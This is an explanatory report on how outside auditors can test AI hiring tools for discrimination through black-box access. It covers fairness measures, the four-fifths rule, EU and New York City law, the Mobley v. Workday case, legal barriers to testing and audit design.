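# Black-box access for bias testing: what it can detect, and how well it protects training data and weights

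## What black-box access gives and what it withholds

In black-box bias testing, an outside auditor checks an AI model for discrimination by sending it inputs the auditor chooses, such as the details of invented job applicants, and comparing the outputs for different groups of people. The model stays on computers that belong to the provider, the organisation that runs it. This arrangement is appealing because outsiders don't have to simply trust the provider's claim that the model is fair, and the provider doesn't have to hand over something it may have spent a great deal to build and lose control of it.

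Most outside scrutiny of the leading AI systems already relies on roughly black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party assessments use public information and products that anyone can use. Developers who grant more access usually do so through one-off contracts, whose terms are rarely public.

### The model and where it runs

A model is a program that turns an input into an output using numbers called weights, rather than rules that a programmer wrote. An automatic procedure called training sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the model's outputs fit a large collection of examples, the training data.

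Take a hiring screener that an employer rents from a software company. For each applicant it takes in 20 numbers, such as years of experience, a test result and months since the last job. In the simplest design the screener multiplies each number by a weight of its own, then adds up the products and a constant:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

The x's describe the applicant. The w's and b are the weights, 21 numbers in all. The screener returns "select" if the score reaches a cut-off and "reject" otherwise. The software company set the weights by training on records of past applicants, who may never have heard of the company. A large language model has billions of weights and a much more complicated formula, but the same terms apply.

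The decision to select or reject an applicant is the label, and the number behind it is the score. Suppose the cut-off is 60, and two applicants who differ in a single input score 71 and 64. The screener selects both, so their labels are identical, and only an auditor who receives scores can see the seven-point difference. Because the formula is a plain sum, the same change in that input would lower another applicant's score from 63 to 56, and the screener would reject them.

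The software company could ship the screener by sending the employer a file containing the weights. Whoever holds the file can run the model without limit, look inside it, alter it and copy it. Or the company could host the screener by keeping the file on its own servers. The employer's software would then send each applicant's 20 numbers through an API, an interface that lets one program send inputs to another and get outputs back. The employer receives only the answers. The company can log every query, limit how many a customer sends, switch to a new version overnight or close an account. An auditor can use the same interface with made-up applicants.

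### Levels of access

Software testers have long distinguished between testing a program from outside and testing it with its workings in view. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, adapted the distinction to AI and added two categories, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box". Applied to the screener, their scheme looks like this:

| Access | What the auditor can do | With the hiring screener |
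|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Choose inputs and see outputs | Submit applicants, read the answers |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal quantities | Also read scores that customers never get |
| De facto white-box | Run any analysis on the model through the provider's systems, without being able to copy the weights | Have the provider's server work out how far each input moves the score |
| White-box | Inspect the weights and internal computations, and retrain the model | Read the 21 numbers |
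| Outside-the-box | Examine material around the model | Read the training records, code, documentation and the company's own test results |

Outside-the-box access is separate from white-box access, and an auditor can have either without the other. An auditor with the complete training records but no connection to the screener could find that the records contain few women, but could not submit a single test applicant to it.

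The line between black-box and grey-box access is not always clear, and the screener's score is a borderline case. Casper and colleagues count a language model's probabilities for possible next words as grey-box information, as does *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), a study of what access an AI audit needs. Whether the screener's score also counts as grey-box depends on the product. If every recruiter sees the score on screen, it is an ordinary output. If recruiters see only "select" or "reject", the score gives an auditor extra information.

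Cen and Alur compare black-box access to the way most people use Google Search or ChatGPT, typing something in and getting something back without seeing how the system works. An auditor with this access can test a screener on hypothetical applicants, even before the employer starts using it. The same test applicants work on a 21-number formula and on a vast neural network, so the auditor does not have to start again if the provider changes its methods. According to Cen and Alur, black-box access also costs less, which makes repeated testing feasible.

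Casper and colleagues point out that a black-box auditor cannot study a system's input and output filters separately from the rest. If the software company has added a rule that rejects every applicant with a foreign phone number before their application reaches the screener, the auditor may notice the rejections but cannot tell whether the rule or the weights produced them. Cen and Alur acknowledge that an auditor also cannot learn from outputs what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

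### From closed to downloadable

Providers have more choices than hosting and shipping. The usual map of them comes from Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, which draws on five years of publicised releases of generative systems (those that produce text, images and the like), from 2018 to 2022. Irene Solaiman, of the AI company Hugging Face, laid out six positions:

- Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the system, and outsiders may not know that it exists. Google's image generator Imagen was an example.
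- Gradual or staged: the developer lets the system out in steps and studies the risks in between. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in 2019 in four sizes over nine months.
- Hosted: the model runs on the provider's servers and people use it through a set interface such as a web page. The image generator Midjourney worked this way.
- API: the model still runs on the provider's side, but outsiders can connect their own programs to it. Some APIs allow queries only, as GPT-3's did at first, and others let a customer train the model further.
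- Downloadable: anyone with permission can take the weights away, though the developer may keep back the training data.
- Fully open: everything is available, the training data included. The language model BLOOM is an example.

Solaiman uses "hosted" more narrowly than its everyday sense, which would also cover a model behind an API because that model runs on somebody else's servers. A person using a hosted model types inputs into a web page one at a time, whereas a program can send thousands of inputs through an API and store the answers, as statistical testing requires. Both types of access fall between closed and downloadable, and the provider keeps the weights in both cases.

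A provider can also gate a release by choosing who gets access. This works fairly well for a hosted model, because the provider can revoke an account, but badly for a downloadable one, because nobody can recall a file. Stability AI first hosted its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to release the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Solaiman observes that, in general, more openness makes a system easier for outsiders to audit and harder for its developer to control.

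The gradient describes the public's access, while the levels of access describe a particular auditor's, and the two can differ. A provider could sell the screener only through an API and still let an auditor inspect the weights at its offices. Anyone who downloads a model gets white-box access to it, but cannot inspect the training data if the provider keeps it secret.

### Unequal outcomes and unequal treatment

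Suppose now that the screener selects 50% of the applicants in group A and 40% of those in group B. With 1,000 applicants in each group, that makes 500 and 400 people. There are two common ways to express the difference:

selection-rate gap = 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10

selection-rate ratio = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8

Researchers also call the gap the demographic parity gap. The gap and the ratio can give quite different impressions. Rates of 95% and 85% have a gap of 0.10 and a ratio of about 0.89. Rates of 15% and 5% have the same gap but a ratio of 0.33, which means members of one group have a third of the other's chances. The ratio also depends on whether one counts acceptances or rejections. In the running example, the screener rejects 50% of group A and 60% of group B, so the gap is 0.10 either way, but the lower rate divided by the higher is 0.83 for rejections and 0.8 for acceptances.

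A ratio of 0.8 is the threshold in the US "four-fifths rule", which is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the laws against job discrimination, adopted the guidelines with three other federal bodies in 1978. Under the rule, federal agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and will generally not regard a rate above four-fifths that way (EEOC, 2024). The screener's ratio is exactly 0.8, so neither half of the rule applies. If it had selected 399 people from group B, the ratio would have been 0.798, and with 401 it would have been 0.802.

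One applicant either way means little, and the guidelines leave room for judgement. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it comes from a handful of people. For example, if five of ten applicants are selected from one group and three of ten from another, the ratio is 0.6, but the difference is only two people.

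Both measures describe outcomes, so neither shows whether the screener treats applicants differently when they differ only in group. If none of the 20 inputs records an applicant's group, two applicants with the same 20 numbers get the same score whatever group they belong to, and in that narrow sense the screener treats them equally. The groups' selection rates can still differ, for instance because the screener marks applicants down for months out of work and people in group B have more often taken time off to care for children.

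A screener can also treat groups unequally and still produce equal outcomes. Suppose one input records the group, and the screener takes five points off everybody in group B. If group B's applicants are stronger on the other 19 inputs, the screener might select 50% of each group. The gap in selection rates would be zero and the ratio 1.0, yet each member of group B would score five points less than an otherwise identical member of group A. An auditor can find unequal outcomes by comparing selection rates across a pool of applicants, though the result depends on who is in the pool. To find unequal treatment, the auditor submits pairs of applicants who differ only in their group.

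In US law, disparate treatment means acting against someone because of race, sex or another protected characteristic, while disparate impact means using a practice that is neutral on its face but falls more heavily on one group. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where an employer required a high-school diploma or a pass in an intelligence test, neither of which had much to do with job performance. A low ratio does not decide such a claim, because the employer can reply that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The person suing can then answer that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

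The rule's legal basis has weakened this year. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a 9 June opinion from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for effects alone, whatever the employer's likely intent, and so push employers to make decisions by race. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. The EEOC also plans to rescind the guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the official agenda projected final action in November 2026 and effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the proposal to the White House for review.

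The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the DOJ opinion does not amend Title VII, the federal statute on job discrimination, or end private or state-law claims of disparate impact. An auditor therefore still has reason to compute the disparate-impact ratio. But a government that cares mainly about intent will care less about a ratio of 0.8 than about what happens to two applicants who differ only in their group.

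### Two claims about the middle ground

The case for testing through an interface rests on a claim about detection and a claim about exposure.

The case for black-box bias testing is that outputs are enough to reveal discrimination. A rejected applicant is harmed by the screener's decision, which is an output that a black-box auditor can observe directly. Cen and Alur argue similarly that an auditor can definitively attribute black-box evidence to the system, while evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive. A lopsided set of training records, for example, makes a biased screener more likely, but it is not itself a biased decision. Google went further in 2021, while lobbying over the European Union's draft AI Act, and said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, giving input/output auditing as its example. Casper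 and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, and even Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, not as sufficient in every case.

In black-box testing, the auditor receives only answers and the model file never leaves the provider's server, but those answers may still expose the weights and training data. The screener computes every answer from its weights, and the weights came from the training data, so a patient outsider with many answers might work backwards. Researchers have recovered weights from some models this way. How much an outsider can recover depends on the model, the detail in the answers and the number of queries. Cen and Alur claim only that black-box access requires no direct access to proprietary algorithms or data, which is weaker than claiming that it gives away neither the weights nor the training data.

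"Exposure" also covers several kinds of loss, the most obvious being a leak of the weights. Someone who obtains them can run the model without paying, remove its safety controls and search it for weaknesses for as long as they like, so Casper and colleagues treat a leak as a danger to the public as well as to trade secrets.

A provider may care as much about protecting the model's abilities as its weights. A competitor can copy those abilities without the weights by collecting the screener's answers for a large number of applicants and training its own model to give the same answers, a technique known as distillation. The provider can then lose customers to the copy, even if the copy's weights look nothing like the original's.

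The people whose records went into the training data also have an interest in keeping it private, separate from the provider's commercial interest. Data-protection law often supports them, and Cen and Alur note that even EU regulators must keep to principles of necessity and proportionality when they handle personal data. These people can be harmed even if nobody copies the model. If an outsider can work out from the screener's answers that a certain woman's record was in the training set (researchers call this membership inference), the outsider learns that she once applied for a job through this software, perhaps while she was working for someone else. That might matter a good deal to her employer, even though a rival software company would have no use for it.

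## Getting access: legal powers, permissions and barriers

An auditor can reach a hosted model as an ordinary user, under a contract with the provider, with a regulator's legal powers or through a lawsuit. Some of these routes provide only records of the model's past outputs for real people, rather than black-box access.

| Route | What the auditor can get | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | Answers to any query that a customer can send | The provider, through its terms and its power to close accounts |
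| Contract | Whatever the provider agrees to, up to code and weights | The provider |
| Regulator's power | Documents, data and test results, sometimes code or weights | The regulator, within limits set by statute |
| Lawsuit | Evidence relevant to the claims | The judge |

### Ordinary users and invited auditors

Public use is the quickest route, since anyone can open a chatbot account and ask the chatbot to rank invented CVs. The hiring screener is harder to access because the software company sells it only to employers. An outsider could apply for jobs at a firm that uses it, but each application yields a single answer, perhaps weeks later, and the outsider cannot tell whether it came from the screener or a recruiter. An auditor who wants to send 2,000 invented applicants through the API needs the software company's permission or an employer willing to lend its account.

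A contract can give auditors much more access. Pymetrics, a company that assessed job applicants with computer games, paid a team at Northeastern University to audit its software and let the team read the source code. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) confirmed in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* that the software checked its models against the four-fifths rule, but they did not examine whether the games predicted job performance. The company's chief executive was a co-author of the paper, and a company that expected a bad result could have declined the audit.

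### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, lets regulators demand access without the provider's consent. It classifies software for recruiting and selecting workers as high-risk. National market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale comply with EU law, do most of the supervision.

Under *Article 74* of the AI Act, published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, an authority can have full access to the provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, as far as the authority's task requires. The provider may have to supply these through an API, but that API delivers documents and data and may not let the authority query the model.

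The authority can get access to source code only as a last resort. It must give reasons and meet two conditions: it needs the code to judge whether the system complies, and testing, auditing and checks of the provider's data and documents "have been exhausted or proved insufficient". The Commission's 2021 draft had only the first condition, so the final text moved towards Google's position that there are better ways to check a system than reading its code.

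Article 74 does not mention weights. The hiring screener's source code might be only a few lines of arithmetic, with the size of the penalty for months out of work set by the weights. An authority could argue that the weights count as code or documentation, but a provider could dispute this.

National bodies that enforce equality law have a weaker power. Under Article 77, if the documents do not settle whether someone has broken that law, an equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests of the system. The equality body is closely involved in the tests but does not get its own access to the model. Since July 2026, it has also had to request documents under the Act through that authority, though it can still ask companies directly where other laws allow.

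Hiring software does not have to meet the high-risk requirements yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation, the new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These include employment and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The EU said it postponed the requirements because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

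The amended law also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before their compliance date, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A company that starts selling the hiring screener to private employers in November 2027 and leaves its design unchanged could keep selling it for years without having to show an authority the training data under Article 74.

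The Commission's powers over general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have applied since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if the information it has requested is not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or to investigate EU-level risks. For this purpose it can ask the provider for an API connection, the source code or another technical route into the model, and can fine a provider that refuses. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* identifies the ability to request this access as the most significant part of the power. Article 92 does not require the Commission to try output tests before it asks for code.

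The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets detailed rules that allow much more access than a customer's API account. The Commission may ask for the weights, for access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and for every level of access that the provider's employees have. It may make the provider switch off logging that would track the Commission's work. It can send independent experts, who must keep business secrets confidential. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with providers over at least the previous 12 months.

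These powers over general-purpose models are not aimed at job discrimination. A rejected applicant cannot start an Article 92 evaluation, and a selection-rate gap at one employer is unlikely to count as a risk to the EU as a whole. The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office a more direct power over hiring tools that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office supervises these tools in place of the national authorities, and can order the company to provide access to them and explain them. It too must wait until December 2027 to enforce the high-risk requirements.

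### Platform data for researchers

Independent researchers get more from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its Article 40 covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including LinkedIn. A researcher who wants internal data applies to a national regulator, which checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. The research must concern systemic risks, which under the law include harm to the right to non-discrimination. If the regulator approves, the platform has 15 days to ask for changes on the grounds that it lacks the data or that releasing them would endanger security or trade secrets. Researchers have been able to apply since 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect.

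Article 40 also requires these platforms to let eligible researchers use data that is already public. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Act, partly for obstructing such research, including by forbidding scraping in its terms of service.

Article 40 provides data but no way to submit test applicants, which limits its use for bias testing. A researcher might obtain records of which LinkedIn members saw a job advert and compare men with women, but could not change one member's sex and run the system again. Article 40 does not cover the hiring screener at all, because software that employers rent is not an online platform.

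### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, forbids employers to use an automated tool to screen candidates unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, but it gives auditors no right of access. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor", which must at least test for disparate impact by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day.

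The required calculations are simple. According to the rule text in ETO AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, the auditor works out the selection rate for each category and then the "impact ratio", which is the ratio of selection rates. For a tool that returns scores, the auditor counts how many people in each category score above the median of the whole sample (ADP TotalSource, 2026). The published ratio can therefore differ from the ratio at the employer's actual cut-off. For example, if 550 of the 1,000 applicants in group A and 450 of the 1,000 in group B score above the median, the published ratio would be 0.82, even if the employer's cut-off produces a ratio of 0.8. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though it would risk a discrimination claim.

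The audit normally uses historical data, which means the tool's results for real applicants. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) also allows other employers' historical data and test data, defined as any data that is not historical. An employer can use test data if there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, but it must explain why. An auditor can therefore complete a lawful bias audit from a spreadsheet, without querying the tool. Such an audit can reveal unequal outcomes among past applicants, but it cannot use matched pairs to test for unequal treatment.

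The spreadsheet may also be incomplete, because many employers do not record applicants' race and gender, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. Because the law does not cover age or disability, *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to it, uses the term "disparate impact audit" rather than "bias audit". Its investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audit reports. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public report they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, with audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

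These low numbers do not prove that most employers were breaking the law. The final version covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether their tools qualify. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website cannot tell whether the company uses no such tool, considers itself exempt or is ignoring the law.

The city has had the same difficulty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). It called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The city's consumer department had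 found one possible violation among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found 17 at the same companies (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the comptroller's newsletter (reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). A complaint-driven system is least likely to catch these employers, because their applicants may not know there is anything to complain about.

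### Applicants in court: *Mobley v. Workday*

A rejected applicant can also complain to the EEOC, which can subpoena an employer's records. But the agency has pulled back from disparate-impact cases, and in September 2025 it began closing complaints based only on disparate impact. This leaves applicants with private lawsuits, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence during discovery.

The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in San Francisco. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use its hiring software, and they rejected him every time. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* that some rejections came within hours, which the plaintiffs regard as a sign of automated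 screening. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claims proceed. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its customers control how they sort and reject applicants.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked her to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes these two filings, which set out Workday's arguments. To belong to the group, a person must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Workday argues that there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from discovery did not include it.

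Workday also argues from the applicants' own statements, which describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless. People who join such a lawsuit mostly did not get the job, so their accounts would look alike whether or not the software had treated them unfairly. However, the statements illustrate how little an applicant can learn from a rejection.

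An auditor who could query the software might learn more, for example by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in graduation year. The federal rules on discovery let a party ask to test or sample electronic material, though a judge can restrict the request to protect trade secrets or avoid excessive cost. The results might also be hard to generalise. Workday says two companies built the three disputed features using different training data, and that each customer chooses which features to switch on and how to configure them. At the hearing on 9 March 2027, the court will decide whether the applicants can sue as a group, not whether the software discriminates.

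Employers may also be liable for discrimination by a tool they cannot inspect. Mills reports that Connecticut's SB 5, in force since 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. An employer there has good reason to insist on a right to test a screening tool before renting it.

### Terms of use and the reasons for them

An auditor who has no contract with the provider and no backing from a regulator or court has only a customer's rights, and providers' terms of use often forbid what an audit involves. OpenAI's terms of December 2024 prohibited extracting outputs automatically, bypassing query limits and trying to discover the models' underlying components. LinkedIn's user agreement forbids false identities, which rules out comparing fake applicants who differ only in race or sex. A provider can close the account of anyone who breaks its terms, or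 sue for breach of contract. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising.

Providers have legitimate reasons for such terms. An auditor and someone distilling a model both send thousands of systematic queries and store the answers, so the provider may not be able to tell them apart from the traffic alone. US trade-secret law protects information only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, and it does not treat reverse engineering as theft. A company that wants to stop customers from working out its formula therefore has to forbid this by contract. The software company might also worry that applicants would game the screener if an auditor published how it scores them.

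Privacy is a separate concern, mainly when tests use real applicants' records. The EU's Digital Omnibus lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as racial origin or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. Providers must also keep the sensitive data from other parties and delete it afterwards. On its face, this prevents a provider that relies on the permission from passing the data to an outside auditor. Testing with invented applicants avoids this problem because it uses no real person's data.

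### Computer-access and copyright law

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punishes anyone who accesses a computer without authorisation or exceeds the access they have. Researchers who planned to test hiring websites for discrimination, using fictitious job-seekers and employers, feared that the Act made it a crime to break the sites' terms of service, and challenged it in court. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court held that merely violating a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the Act. The judge then dismissed the case without deciding whether the First Amendment protected the research, because the researchers no longer faced prosecution for it.

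A district court's ruling does not bind other courts, but later developments have mostly been consistent with it. The Supreme Court read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), though it left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would not charge people merely for creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites in violation of the sites' terms. The department can change that policy, and it does not stop a provider from suing or closing the account.

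Copyright law may also restrict testing. Section 1201 of the US copyright statute forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. In 2024, supporters of AI research, backed by the Justice Department's computer-crime section, requested an exemption that would cover research into bias in generative AI. The Librarian refused after the Copyright Office concluded that the obstacles came from providers' control of their own platforms, not from section 1201, so an exemption would not remove them. The refusal does not make ordinary querying illegal, but it leaves some doubt about research that involves bypassing a technical barrier. It also leaves providers' contractual powers unchanged.

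### A safe harbour for researchers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the companies themselves remove these threats by making two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also protect them from losing their accounts. To keep impostors out, a university or another trusted body could vet researchers in advance, or the company could review suspensions through a transparent appeals process. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

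Independent vetting matters because a company that picks its own researchers can favour sympathetic ones, and several companies already ran their own access programmes. Vetting also partly answers the worry about distillation, since the provider would know who was sending the thousands of queries. A vetted researcher could still misuse the answers or let somebody steal them, so the provider would have reason to keep some limits. A safe harbour helps only people who can already use the model. The software company could promise never to punish good-faith researchers and still deny them access by selling the hiring screener only to employers.

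## Designing the test: measures, test cases and number of queries

An auditor who can send applicants to the hiring screener has to choose a measure of bias, then a set of test applicants (the audit set), then a number of queries. These choices determine what the auditor can prove from the screener's answers. They are made in this order because some measures work only with certain kinds of applicant, and both the measure and the audit set affect how many queries the auditor needs.

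### Rates and error rates

The selection-rate gap is the easiest measure to compute through an interface, because the auditor needs only each applicant's group and the screener's answer. Other measures compare how often the screener is wrong about each group, so the auditor also needs to know whether each applicant would have done the job well.

A common measure of this kind is the equal opportunity gap, the difference between two groups' true positive rates. The true positive rate is the share of suitable applicants whom the screener selects. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, with 500 suitable in group A and 400 in group B. The screener selects 90% of the suitable applicants in each group (450 and 360), plus 50 unsuitable applicants from group A and 40 from group B. It selects 500 applicants from group A and 400 from group B in total, so the selection-rate gap is still 0.10,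 but the equal opportunity gap is zero.

A model can also have a small gap in selection rates but a large gap in equal opportunity. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, trained models on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained one of these models to give men and women similar rates of favourable predictions. Its selection-rate gap was only 0.4 percentage points, so an auditor who looked only at selection rates would have passed it, but its equal opportunity gap was 32 points.

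True outcomes are hard to obtain in hiring. An employer learns how well people perform only if it hires them, so nobody knows how many rejected applicants were suitable. The true positive rate depends on that number. The auditor could ask experienced recruiters to judge the rejected applicants, but the recruiters may share the bias that the audit is meant to find. Invented applicants have no true outcome. Most tests of hiring software through an interface therefore have to rely on selection rates or scores.

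### Pairs, samples and records

An auditor can submit matched pairs of invented applicants, submit a sample of real ones, or analyse records of past decisions without submitting anybody.

| Test cases | What they can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | Whether a signal of group membership changes the answer | How large the gap is among real applicants |
| Sample of real applicants | The selection-rate gap in that population | Which inputs cause the gap |
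| Historical records | The gap in past decisions | What the model would have done with different applicants |

Matched pairs come from research on human recruiters. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes a 2004 experiment in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered real job adverts with fictitious applications. They gave some applicants distinctively White names and others distinctively Black names, then compared how often employers called each group back.

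*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) adapts the design to language models. The study started from 6,006 real job postings and created 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates, four pairs for each posting. It drew the names at random from lists of distinctively Black and White names, and chose schools and past employers to suit the posting's location and industry. To study sex as well as race, it expanded each pair into four versions.

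A pair isolates the effect of the signal, but the signal may suggest more than the auditor intended, as when a first name suggests a person's age or social class as well as their race. Varying a name or group would find nothing in the hiring screener, because its 20 input numbers include neither. The auditor could instead vary an input that might stand in for group membership, such as months since the last job. That would show how heavily the screener penalises a career break, but the auditor would also need to know how often each group takes breaks to work out how much the penalty contributes to the gap between groups.

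A sample of real applicants contains those patterns, so the result holds for the population the sample came from, and perhaps for no other. Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, simulated a job market of 2,000 people in which 63% of one gender applied for the job and only 23% of the other. An auditor who tests a screener only on applicants learns nothing about the people who did not apply, some of whom may have had good reason to expect rejection.

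In the same simulation, getting older raised the chance of an interview for one gender and lowered it for the other. Hansen and Loftus examined a popular way of explaining black-box models, which is to plot a model's average output as a single input changes. They warn that averaging over everybody can hide such effects, because a bonus for older men and a penalty for older women partly cancel out. An auditor who suspects such an interaction has to test older women separately.

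Historical records can provide evidence of bias even when the auditor cannot query the model. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes how the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated a fraud-detection algorithm for childcare benefits in 2021. The institute had only counts of the algorithm's correct and incorrect decisions for each group. Its analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

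### Guessing who belongs to which group

With real applicants, the auditor often has no record of race or sex and has to infer it from names, addresses or photographs. Errors in this inference distort the result. Suppose the screener selects 50% of group A and 40% of group B, and the auditor has 1,000 applicants from each group but puts 20% of each in the wrong one. The people labelled "A" are then 800 from group A and 200 from group B, and the screener selects 48% of them. It selects 42% of the people labelled "B", so the auditor measures a gap of 6 percentage points instead of 10.

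The measured gap has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.06, and the ratio has risen from 0.8 to 0.875, which is above the four-fifths threshold. More queries would not help, because the estimate would converge to 0.06.

This calculation assumes that the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the screener's decisions. If they are related, the audit can overstate or understate the gap. For example, an auditor who identifies group B by postcode will mostly find members who live in neighbourhoods where group B is concentrated. If the screener rejects people from those areas more often, perhaps because more of them are out of work, the audit will overstate the gap.

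Zaccour and colleagues left this problem out of their simulations by assuming that the auditor knows everybody's group. They cite Kallus and colleagues, who found proxies unreliable for measuring disparities. Matched pairs avoid the problem because the auditor assigns the signal.

### What incomplete and altered data do to the result

An auditor who wants records of real applicants usually has to get them from the provider, the employer or a public body, and privacy rules encourage these organisations to share as little as possible. Zaccour and colleagues tested how sharing less data affects an audit. They used records of 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia and 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State. They trained a model to predict reoffending in Georgia and another to predict public health insurance coverage in New York, then measured each model's racial disparity on the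 30% of records held back from training. They repeated this over 100 random splits of the data to get a 95% range for the disparity.

Then they degraded the held-back data in various ways and checked how many of the new estimates still fell inside that range. They also made a version of each case with a much larger disparity, which gave four cases in total. The percentages below run from the worst of the four cases to the best.

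| What the auditor receives | Estimates inside the full-data range |
|---|---|
| 30% of the records | 64–72% |
| 3% of the records | 18–24% |
| All records, without the least important input | 12–93% |
| All records, with 5% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | under 1% to 73% |
| Totals for each group, with light noise | 100% |
| Totals for each group, with heavy noise | 63–99% |
| Synthetic records | under 1% to 7% |

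An estimate outside the range can still support the right conclusion, as when a true gap of 0.30 is estimated at 0.26. Misleading estimates are most likely when the true gap is small. In the parole case, where the true gap was 7 points, more than 10% of the estimates from samples of 1,000 people indicated bias against the wrong group, as did a quarter of those from samples of 500.

The noise in the table is a form of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change the published figures. The researchers added random noise to the counts of correct and incorrect decisions for each group, using a setting called epsilon to control the amount. With light noise (epsilon of 1), a typical count is off by about one person, and with heavy noise (0.05), by about 20. An error of 20 has little effect on the audit's 7,750 parole records, but it can hide the difference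 between two groups in a sample of 1,000. For a sample of that size, Zaccour and colleagues recommend an epsilon of at least 0.5.

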